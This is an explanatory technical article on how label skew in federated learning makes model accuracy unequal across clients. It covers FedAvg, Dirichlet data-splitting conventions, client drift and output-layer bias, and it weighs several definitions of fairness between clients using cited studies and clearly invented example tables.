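# Accuracy differences between clients in federated learning under label skew, and measuring them with the Gini coefficient

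## Federated learning, label skew and fairness between clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server. The server combines the copies into a single global model and sends that out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type on their phones are good training data, but a company has good reason not to store them because they can include private information such as passwords.

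*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between cross-device and cross-silo settings. In the cross-device setting, a typical phone application, such as Google's Gboard keyboard, has between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server uses 50 to 5,000 in any one round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that would all gain from a shared model but cannot share their records for legal or commercial reasons. A hospital can take part in every round and the server can identify it, whereas a phone probably takes part once and the server cannot look it up afterwards.

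All clients receive the same global model, but their data differ, so a model with good average accuracy can be accurate at one hospital and close to useless at another. This is partly due to the training objective.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients that are available. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
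2. It sends them the current global model, a long list of parameters *w*.
3. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, which means many small changes to the parameters, each lowering the error on a small batch of examples. A client may go through its data once or several times.
4. The client returns the changed copy, or just its difference from *w*.
5. The server averages the copies, weighting each by the number of training examples the client holds. The average is the new *w*.

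A phone application typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds. Behind them stands an objective, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$F(w) = \sum_{k} p_k F_k(w), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of the model on client *k*'s examples (the loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse), $n_k$ is the number of examples that client has, and $n$ is the total over all clients. $F$ is therefore the average loss over all $n$ examples pooled together, and each client's weight depends only on how many examples it has. If a client holds 2% of the data, a rise of 1.0 in its loss increases $F$ about as much as a rise of 0.02 in every other client's loss.

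FedAvg minimises this objective only approximately. McMahan and colleagues point out that if every client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of the copies equals one ordinary gradient step on $F$. This equality no longer holds when clients take several local steps, but training then needs far fewer rounds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their convolutional network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with single steps and 18 with heavy local training when the images were distributed to clients at random. When most clients held images of only two digits, heavy local training reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 173, a much smaller reduction.

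Most rounds also involve only some of the clients, so the server rescales the weights of those present to sum to one, as *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) sets out. For example, three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a round without the largest client, the other two have weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

In *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?*, Michieli and Ozay object to weighting clients by how much data they have, because a few clients with a lot of data can pull the model toward the classes they see. They gave every participating client the same weight instead. With ten clients per round, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.9% on a synthetic dataset but fell from 42.4% to 42.1% on next-character prediction in Shakespeare. These figures measure the global model's overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the small clients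 were any better off.

### Label skew and other ways in which data differ

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes from the same distribution and none depends on another. If someone dealt all the examples out to clients at random, each client's loss would on average equal the overall loss. All other data is non-IID, including nearly all data held by real clients. Avent and colleagues classify the ways data can be non-IID by splitting the distribution of inputs *x* (such as images) and labels *y* (their classes) into parts.

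Label skew means that the proportions of the classes differ between clients, while examples of a given class look alike everywhere. For example, kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos, and a hospital that specialises in certain diseases has more records of them. Under feature skew, the inputs differ but the relationship between input and label stays the same, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Quantity skew means that clients have different amounts of data.

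Two other cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Inputs with the same label can look different, as when parked cars are covered in snow in only some parts of a country. The same input can also have different labels, as when two people would finish a sentence differently. These terms are used loosely. For example, *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) counts differences in appearance within a class as feature skew.

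Label skew reduces accuracy more than other kinds of skew, at least in the standard experiments. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, tested FedAvg and three algorithms derived from it on nine datasets, mostly with ten clients, and found the worst results when each client held a single class. Feature skew and quantity skew had little effect on FedAvg. The effect of label skew also depends on the task. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) fell steadily as the skew grew, whereas accuracy on MNIST barely changed until each client had only one digit. Both groups tested the global model and reported a single accuracy for each setting, which does not show how accuracy varied between clients.

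Quantity skew alone should not make accuracy differ much between clients. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the model has the same expected accuracy for each of them, however little data some contribute. Quantity skew becomes a problem when combined with label skew, because the weights $p_k$ then bias the model towards the class mix of the largest clients.

### Simulating label skew

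Real federated data are hard to obtain, for the same privacy reasons that make people want federated learning, and experimenters can't vary how skewed the data are. So they usually split a public dataset among simulated clients, in one of two main ways.

The older way to simulate label skew is to fix the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two shards. Most clients get two digits, but some get only one, because about 19 of the 199 shards left after a client's first hold the same digit. In a tidier version, Li, Diao and colleagues assign each client *k* classes at random, then divide each class equally among the clients that have it. Clients may then have different amounts of data, because each client gets half of a class shared by two clients but only a fifth of one shared by five.

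The other way uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. A single number, α, controls how uneven the proportions are. With a very large α, every client has the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client comes close to holding one class. The table gives invented mixes for six clients with 100 examples each. These mixes are about as concentrated as real draws on average.

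| α | Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | B | 0 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| 0.1 | C | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | D | 4 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 31 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | E | 17 | 2 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | F | 11 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

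One way to measure how concentrated a client's data are is the probability that two random examples from that client belong to the same class. For $C$ classes, this probability averages $(\alpha+1)/(C\alpha+1)$. With ten classes, that is 0.55 at α = 0.1 and 0.18 at α = 1, compared with 0.10 for a perfectly even mix. The same α gives a different level of concentration on a dataset with a different number of classes. With a hundred classes, α = 0.1 gives 0.10, which means a client's data are about as varied as an even mix of ten classes.

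The same α can also mean different things on the same dataset. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class mix from Dir(α**p**), where **p** is the overall class distribution. With ten equally common classes, **p** is 0.1 for each class, so α = 1 gives each class a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and produces clients like A, B and C. Other papers use α itself as the parameter for each class, as in the table. A reader comparing results at "α = 1" has to check which convention each paper uses.

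Papers also differ in whether they draw a class mix for each client or, for each class, the shares that go to the various clients. Hsu and colleagues draw a class mix for each client and give every client 500 images. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) also draws the proportions client by client, at α = 0.1. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), the earlier paper whose idea Hsu and colleagues extended, instead splits each class over the clients. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a study of eye scans, does the same with each diagnosis, with α at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The two schemes are easy to confuse. For example, *FedAgain* (2026), on identifying kidney stones, cites Hsu and colleagues for its partition but splits each class over the clients.

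With many clients and equally common classes, the two schemes give similar class mixes but different client sizes. Splitting each of ten equal classes over 100 clients gives client sizes whose standard deviation is about 95% of the mean at α = 0.1, and about 31% at α = 1. An experiment on label skew then also involves quantity skew, with very unequal weights $p_k$. Of the papers with label skew surveyed in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), 60.3% do not mention quantity skew, even where their way of splitting the data creates it. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends reporting α, the random seeds, which classes each client has and a histogram of client sizes. That would settle most of these ambiguities, though papers should also name the scheme.

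### Performance fairness

Whatever the source of the skew, the result to examine is each client's accuracy. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) defines one model as fairer than another if its accuracies $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ across the same *m* clients are more uniform, where $a_k$ is the accuracy on client *k*'s own test data. This definition ranks models but does not establish whether any one of them is fair. It also does not specify how to measure uniformity. The paper mostly uses the variance, and the Gini coefficient is another candidate.

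By this definition alone, a model that is right 10% of the time for every client would be fairer than one whose accuracy ranges from 80% to 95%. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues avoid this by aiming for more uniform accuracy while keeping the average the same, or nearly the same. *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) includes a similar condition in its definition. It compares only models whose average loss is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable, and selects the one with the lowest variance.

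"Fairness" has other meanings in this literature. Fairness between demographic groups means that the model does not discriminate by a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, regardless of which client holds a person's data. Fairness by contribution means that clients who supply more or better data get more in return, which can conflict with equal accuracy. Tsai and colleagues use the word to mean that every client gets enough chances to take part in training.

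Two invented federations of five hospitals show what a mean can hide. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation A | 82 | 81 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| Federation B | 96 | 95 | 93 | 88 | 28 | 80 |

Four of the five hospitals in federation B have higher accuracy than any in federation A, but the fifth has a model it cannot use. The standard deviation of accuracy across hospitals is 1.4 points in A and 26 in B. Weighting the average by hospital size can be even more misleading. If the fifth hospital in each federation holds 2% of the test examples and the others share the rest equally, accuracy over the pooled examples is 80.5% in A and 91.7% in B, so B appears clearly better.

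On data from a network of vehicle sensors, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues compared the usual objective with one that puts more weight on clients with high loss. The second objective raised average accuracy only from 87.3% to 87.7%, but it raised the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9%. The best-served tenth lost less than two percentage points. Irshaid and colleagues reported results for plain FedAvg under simulated label skew, with 100 clients, five of which trained in each round. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, mean accuracy at α = 0.01 was 78.0%, and the worst tenth averaged 30.4%. On CIFAR-10, the worst tenth trailed the mean by 10 points at α = 1 and by 29 points at α = 0.01.

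## Why label skew gives clients unequal accuracy

All clients receive the same model, so any difference in their accuracy must come from their test data. Under label skew, those data differ only in how many examples of each class they contain. A client's accuracy then depends on its class proportions and on the model's recall for each class, meaning the share of that class's examples that the model gets right. If a proportion $\pi_{kc}$ of client *k*'s test examples belongs to class *c*, and the recall on that class is $r_c$, the client's accuracy is

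$$a_k = \sum_c \pi_{kc}\, r_c$$

A client's accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by the client's class proportions. This assumes each client tests the model on its own class mix. On one shared test set, a single global model would have the same accuracy for every client.

Suppose a model has recalls of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on three classes. A client with 80% of its examples in the first class and 10% in each of the others gets an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. A client with 80% in the third class and 10% in each of the others gets 0.56, and one with an even mix gets 0.70. Every client's accuracy must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If all three recalls were 0.7, every client would get 0.70 whatever its label mix, so label skew makes accuracy unequal only when recalls differ between classes.

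### When the identity holds

The identity holds only if the recall on a class is the same at every client, which follows if examples of that class have the same distribution at every client. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2022) define label skew by this condition, p(x|y) equal across clients, in *Modeling Global Distribution for Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew*. Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2024) use the same definition in *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*. They also write a model's expected loss as a sum of class losses weighted by class shares, which is the same identity with loss in place of accuracy.

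Some papers, such as *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), instead require p(y|x) to be equal across clients, meaning that the same input has the same label everywhere. This does not ensure that the model has equal recall on a given class at every client. Two clinics may agree on the diagnosis for every possible image, yet one may have mostly early, faint cases of a disease, and the model's recall on that disease will be lower there. Simulated splits normally have equal p(x|y) across clients because experimenters divide the images within each class at random, but real data meet this condition only roughly.

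FedISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, provides an example of real class mixes. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) lists the sizes and class proportions of five clients. The last column of the table below applies the identity to a hypothetical model with a recall of 0.9 on the most common class and 0.5 on the other seven.

| Client | Images | Share in the commonest class | Accuracy of the invented model |
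|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 34.0% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3,954 | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3,359 | 54.6% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2,258 | 35.9% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 814 | 53.3% | 0.71 |

Client 1 supplies more than half of the images but has the lowest accuracy, by a small margin, because its images are the most varied. A large client's strong influence on the model does not guarantee it good accuracy.

### How much inequality a given α produces

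For simulated clients, the identity also predicts how far accuracies will spread. The calculation that follows is original, not a published result. Suppose each client's class proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter α for each of $C$ classes. Each proportion then has variance $(C-1)/(C^2(C\alpha+1))$, and any two have covariance $-1/(C^2(C\alpha+1))$. Putting these into the variance of the weighted sum gives

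$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{C\sum_c r_c^2 - \left(\sum_c r_c\right)^2}{C^2(C\alpha+1)} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{C\alpha+1}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the $C$ recalls around their plain mean. The table gives the standard deviation of client accuracy when the recalls have a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Classes | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

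As α approaches zero, the spread between clients approaches the full 0.15. In the other convention, α is the total over all classes and the denominator is α + 1. With ten equally common classes, "α = 1" then gives a spread of 0.106 instead of 0.045.

The formula assumes pure label skew, one global model, a class mix drawn separately for each client, and test sets large enough that chance adds little to the spread. It also counts all clients equally, whatever their size. It gives an average over many possible sets of clients, so the result for a particular set of ten can differ a good deal from it.

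The formula assumes that the recalls do not depend on the class mixes drawn, which is the assumption most likely to fail. It is reasonable with hundreds of clients of similar size. With five or ten clients, the largest client's class mix affects which classes the model learns well, so that client will tend to do better than the formula implies. Stronger skew also tends to make the recalls less equal. With ten classes, going from α = 1 to α = 0.1 multiplies the spread by 2.3 if the recalls stay the same, and by more if they become less equal.

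### Why recalls differ between classes

Some classes are harder to classify than others; cats, for example, look more like dogs than like ships. Even a model trained on pooled data would therefore have unequal recall across classes, and federated training adds to these differences.

FedAvg's objective favours classes that are common overall. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, write a client's loss as the sum of its class losses, each multiplied by the client's share of that class. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, each class has a weight equal to its share of the pooled examples. In the FedISIC figures above, that weight is 48% for the most common class and about 1% for each of the two rarest. A model that never predicted one of those rare classes would lose only about one percentage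 point of pooled accuracy but would be useless to a clinic that specialised in that disease.

Unequal class frequencies cannot be the whole explanation, because most simulations use datasets whose classes are equally common. In CIFAR-10, every class has the same number of images, so all classes have the same weight when every client takes part. Recall still differs between classes because of what happens during local training.

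#### Client drift

Each client trains its copy of the model to lower only its own loss. Under label skew, the clients' losses have their minima at different parameter values, so the copies move apart, which researchers call client drift. The average of the copies may not be close to the minimum of the overall objective.

Local training under label skew has a large effect on accuracy for individual classes. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* reports an experiment with five clients on skewed CIFAR-10 data, which measured accuracy on each class after 400 rounds of training, before and after a further local update. After the update, a client's copy was more accurate than the global model on classes the client had many examples of, much less accurate on those it had few of, and almost never correct on those it had none of. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024),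 in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They also found that one client's copy still often misclassified rare classes as common ones when trained with a loss designed to correct for class imbalance.

Opposite biases cancel poorly in the server's average of the copies if few clients have a given class. In *FedCC*, Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten clients a single CIFAR-10 class. FedAvg and the other existing methods they tested reached at most 12.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A model that put every image in the same class would score 10% on average, with 100% for one client and zero for the other nine.

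That experiment had only 15 rounds, each with 20 passes through the local data, so the local models could drift a lot in each round. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, label skew mainly slows training by making clients' gradients point in different directions, and it affects final accuracy when the number of rounds is limited. Some of the measured inequality may therefore come from stopping early.

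Skewed clients can still improve the global model. Tsai and colleagues ran experiments in which 90% of clients had all ten classes and the rest had two, four or seven. Excluding the skewed clients lowered the global model's accuracy, although training converged in fewer rounds.

#### Bias in the output layer

The last layer of a classifier is where the class proportions act most directly. It holds one list of weights $w_c$ for each class, and multiplies it by the features $h$ that the earlier layers extract from an image. The result is the class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. With the usual loss function, each training example changes the weights by

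$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=c] - p_c\big)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class *c*. The bracket is positive for the example's true class and negative for every other class. If a client has no examples of a class, every step of local training pushes that class's score down for images like the client's own.

Rare classes can suffer the same fate. Take a common class *j* with $n_j$ examples and a rare class *r* with $n_r$. The rare examples push their own class's score up, and the common examples push it down. Ignoring other classes and treating each class's examples as identical, the net effect on the rare class's own examples is downward when

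$$\frac{n_j}{n_r} > \frac{(1-p_r^{(r)})\,\lVert h^{(r)}\rVert^2}{p_r^{(j)}\; h^{(r)}\!\cdot h^{(j)}}$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ and $h^{(r)}$ are the average feature vectors of the common and rare classes, and their dot product is assumed to be positive. The model gives class *r* an average probability of $p_r^{(r)}$ on its own examples and $p_r^{(j)}$ on examples of the common class. The inequality simplifies the bound in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, and the dot product is half the squared length of the rare class's vector, the right-hand side is 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 8. Local training then makes the model worse at recognising the rare class when the client has more than eight common examples for each rare one. This threshold is lower when the two classes look more alike.

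Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, looked for this bias inside trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 over ten clients at α = 0.1, gave each client's copy of the model the same test images, and compared the copies' outputs layer by layer. The similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the output layer. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that deeper layers are also less alike across clients in ResNets and vision transformers, and that clients whose layers are more alike tend to have higher accuracy. This is a correlation, and label skew could well cause both the differences between layers and the lower accuracy.

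In a more direct test, Luo and colleagues froze every layer except the output layer after training, then retrained only that layer on pooled data, which a real federation could not do.

| α | FedAvg accuracy | After retraining the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 57.5% |

The figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the output layer is the primary reason for the loss of accuracy. Retraining that layer added four to six points at each level of skew, but accuracy still fell by 15.0 points between α = 0.5 and α = 0.05, compared with 16.3 points before retraining. Most of the damage from stronger skew was therefore in the earlier layers, or at least retraining the output layer could not repair it.

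#### Forgetting from round to round

A round does not reliably make up for drift in the one before, because a class may be well represented among the clients in one round and nearly absent in the next. With ten equally large clients per round, ten classes and α = 0.1, a given class makes up 10% of a round's data on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues measured the global model's accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class under similar conditions, with ten of 100 clients training in each round. When the data were IID, accuracy was similar across classes in every round. At α = 0.1, it often dropped sharply on classes that the previous round's model had recognised well. To find out where the loss occurred, they tested models on a second class mix for each client, weighted towards the classes it had fewest examples of. Accuracy on this mix fell during local training,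 and the averaged model lost accuracy on it too. They call this forgetting because it resembles how a network loses an old skill when trained on a new task.

Averaging the clients' models can also reduce accuracy. In *Flashback* (2024), Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues compared class accuracies at three points in a round: in the old global model, in the clients' locally trained copies, and in the new global model. Some accuracy was lost during local training, and some that the copies had kept was lost when the server averaged them. They measure the total loss as the average drop per class, counting gains as zero. If one of ten classes gains 20 points, another loses 20 and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't change and their measure is 2 points. A client whose examples all belong to the class that got worse loses the full 20.

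Which clients get low accuracy can therefore depend on the round in which training stops. Reporting only the best round does not show this. Guo and colleagues report the highest accuracy that the global model reached during training. Even by this measure, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.5% at α = 0.5 to 62.9% at α = 0.05. All ten clients took part in every round, so changes in participation cannot explain the fall.

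Drift, output-layer bias and forgetting are largely the same process described in terms of parameters, layers and classes respectively, so their effects should not be added up as if the three were separate causes.

### Does pretraining protect the worst-served client?

Strong label skew does not always do much harm. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a network to recognise 38 kinds of healthy and diseased leaves, with the images split over five clients. FedAvg reached 98.8% with IID data and 97.8% at α = 0.1, although in one of the α = 0.1 splits a client had only 19 of the classes. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. All clients took part in every round and went through their data only once per round, which also limits drift, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the small drop.

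Here too, a client can have low accuracy even when overall accuracy is high. The rarest class makes up 0.3% of the images, so a recall of zero on it would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, examined the worst-served client. They compared TextCNN, a small network of 2.7 million parameters trained from scratch, with DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They adapted DistilBERT with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 630,000 here. The main task was AG News, which has 120,000 training articles in four equally common topics. They split these articles over ten clients and trained with FedAvg. At α = 0.1, the smallest client had 118 articles and the largest had 34,742.

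The table gives their results in per cent. The gap is the mean client accuracy minus the lowest client accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | α | TextCNN mean | TextCNN worst | TextCNN gap | DistilBERT mean | DistilBERT worst | DistilBERT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 32.2 | 80.8 | 30.7 | 50.1 |
| AG News | 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 1.3 |
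| AG News | 1 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 5.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| AG News | 5 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment140 | 0.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 18.6 | 43.1 |
| Sentiment140 | 1 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 13.2 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0.0 |

On AG News, the pretrained model had the larger gap at α = 0.1 and the smaller gap from α = 0.5 upwards, where both gaps were under 6 points. Naseer and Shoaib call this a fairness paradox. They suggest that large clients shift the added weights towards their own classes, overwriting what the small client's copy has learned, but they did not measure this interference.

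The paradox did not appear on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative, where the pretrained model had the smaller gap at α = 0.1 as well. Naseer and Shoaib attribute this to a better match between the pretraining text and the tweets. That explanation is hard to accept because news articles resemble Wikipedia more than tweets do.

Their scoring rule explains some of these numbers. They tested each client only on the examples in the shared test set whose classes appear in that client's training data. A client with a single article on sport is therefore tested on the same sports examples as a client with thousands. Once every client has at least one example of every class, they all have the same test set, so a single global model has the same accuracy for every client and the gap is zero.

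If the split was drawn in one of the usual ways, about a third of the 40 client-class combinations on AG News would be empty at α = 0.1, just over 1% at α = 0.5, and almost none at α = 1. This rule may explain much of the gap's sharp fall from α = 0.1 to α = 0.5, which Naseer and Shoaib interpret as a critical threshold. If clients had kept their own class mixes and the recalls had stayed the same, the standard deviation would have fallen by a factor of only 1.5, according to the formula above. The rule produces gaps of exactly zero, like DistilBERT's, when no client lacks a class. TextCNN used the same splits, so its gaps of 5.6 and 3.1 points do not fit the stated procedure.

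The evidence for the paradox at α = 0.1 is also weak. It comes from one random seed, and therefore one split of AG News. The two models also used different optimisers and different numbers of local epochs per round (five for TextCNN, one for DistilBERT). The paper is also inconsistent about the accuracy of TextCNN's worst-served client. The results table and a figure caption give 54.5%, but one passage says it settled at 32.2%, which is the size of the gap in the table, and another says it peaked at 32.3%. If 32.2% were the accuracy, TextCNN's gap would be 54.4 points, larger than DistilBERT's, and there would be no paradox.

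Naseer and Shoaib also tried giving small clients more influence when averaging the clients' added weights, by counting each client in proportion to $(1/n_k)^\beta$, where $n_k$ is its number of examples. After 20 rounds at α = 0.1, the worst-served client had an accuracy of 20.5% with plain FedAvg, 19.6% with β = 0.1 and 17.4% with β = 0.5. They describe β = 0.1 as the aggressive setting and β = 0.5 as the softer one, but under their formula the smallest client counts 1.8 times as much as the largest with β = 0.1 and 17 times as much with β = 0.5. They also say that β = 0.1 did worse than β = 0.5, but their own figures show the opposite.

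If the results are read according to the formula, they get worse as the weighting gets stronger, but differences of one to three points in a single round are too small to rank the three settings. Under plain FedAvg, DistilBERT's worst-client accuracy varied between 15% and 32% from round 15 to round 50. Neither weighted setting came close to fixing the worst-served client's low accuracy in this run.

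## Deciding what should be equal

If a model is right 90% of the time at one clinic and 50% at another, training may have given too little weight to the second clinic's data, or that clinic's cases may be hard for any model. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what the evaluator thinks should be equal. The evaluator can ask for equal accuracy, for the highest possible accuracy at the client where it is lowest, for an equal gain over the accuracy each client could reach by training alone, or only that no client gets lower accuracy than it would by training alone.

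These aims can lead to different choices of model. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for five models on the same four clients. Client 4's task is harder because most of its examples belong to classes that look alike.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Model P | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
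| Model Q | 75 | 73 | 70 | 62 | 70 | 62 |
| Model R | 94 | 84 | 74 | 54 | 76.5 | 54 |
| Model S | 97 | 92 | 84 | 51 | 81 | 51 |
| Model T | 98 | 95 | 90 | 45 | 82 | 45 |

An evaluator who wants equal accuracy across clients would choose P, and one who wants the lowest client accuracy to be as high as possible would choose Q. One who wants equal gains would choose R, which puts every client four points above its own baseline. Neither R nor S leaves any client less accurate than it would be training alone, and S has the higher mean of the two. T has the highest mean, but it leaves client 4 five points below the accuracy it could reach without the federation.

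### The case for and against each aim

Equal accuracy needs no information beyond the accuracies, and it gives every client the same quality of service. Its weakness is that it favours P over Q, even though Q is better for all four clients. A tolerance on the mean, like the one Kharaghani and colleagues use, prevents this levelling down, but the model selected then depends largely on the tolerance. The most uniform model is S within 2 points of the best mean, R within 6 points, and Q within 12 points.

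Maximizing the lowest client accuracy rules out P and gives client 4 twelve points more than it could reach alone. This aim is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. It doesn't account for how much the other clients lose. Clients 1 and 2 do 15 and 7 points worse under Q than alone, so they have good reason to leave. A single client with badly labelled data could also hold back the whole federation, since no model would do well on its test set.

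Equal gain allows for differences in difficulty, so client 4 doesn't have to reach 90%. But a low baseline can also come from having little data. A poor clinic with 200 labelled images may get low accuracy when it trains alone, even if its task is no harder than the other clients', and an equal gain would then preserve its disadvantage. Gains are also equal when federated training lowers every client's accuracy by the same amount.

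The no-worse-off condition is the least a self-interested client would require before joining, but it does not determine how the benefits are shared. Under S, it holds for both clients 3 and 4, although client 3 gains 14 points and client 4 gains one. The condition therefore works better as a constraint on the other aims than as an aim of its own.

*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) proposes equalising a client's total reduction in loss over the training rounds it joins, divided by the share of time it is available. A phone available 80% of the time with a total reduction of 0.8 and a phone available 20% of the time with a total reduction of 0.2 would count as equally treated. This measure helps to show whether the server neglects phones that are rarely online, but it does not measure the final model's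 accuracy on either phone.

### Training alone as a baseline

Two of the aims depend on how well each client could do alone. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (Mueller and Street, 2026) defines a client's gain as its accuracy with the federation minus its accuracy with a model trained only on its own data, and calls a negative gain negative transfer. It also compares the two models' predictions example by example. If the federation corrects 10 of a hospital's errors per 100 patients and introduces 8 new ones, the gain is only two percentage points, even though predictions changed for 18 patients.

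Under strong label skew, the baseline can be high even when the local model is poor. A client with 91% of its examples in one class gets 91% accuracy by always predicting that class. If all its examples belong to one class, it gets 100%, which no global model can beat. At a hospital, such a model would miss every case of the diseases it never predicts, and detecting those rare cases is a main reason for a hospital to join a federation. They count for little or nothing when the local and global models are compared on the client's own class mix.

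*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) reports how many clients did better by training alone. The researchers trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, and split CIFAR-10 over 100 simulated clients at α = 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they estimated each client's accuracy from the recall on each class and the client's class proportions, using the identity from the previous section.

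| Way of combining updates | Reddit users better off alone | CIFAR-10 clients better off alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.2% | 1% |
| Differential privacy | 21.2% | 11% |
| Median | 52.2% | 34% |

Differential privacy limits the size of each update and adds noise, so the model reveals little about any one client. Taking the median of the updates protects the model from malicious clients. Both methods reduce the influence of unusual clients, which are the most likely to get low accuracy from a shared model. The low figures for CIFAR-10 under plain averaging are unsurprising, since each client training alone had only about 500 images and the skew was fairly mild.

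*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022) turned this kind of count into a measure by taking the fraction of clients whose own requirement the global model meets. If each client requires the global model to do at least as well as the model it would train alone, the fraction in the invented example is 25% for P, 50% for Q, 75% for T and 100% for R and S.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients that act on such a comparison. In each round, a client accepts the global model only if it beats the client's current local model on the client's validation data. Otherwise the client keeps training its own model and sends no new update. With FedAvg, participation was at most 11.3% on any of three image datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.6% in the more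 skewed of two splits. Forcing all clients to take part in the first five rounds raised that accuracy to 47.7%.

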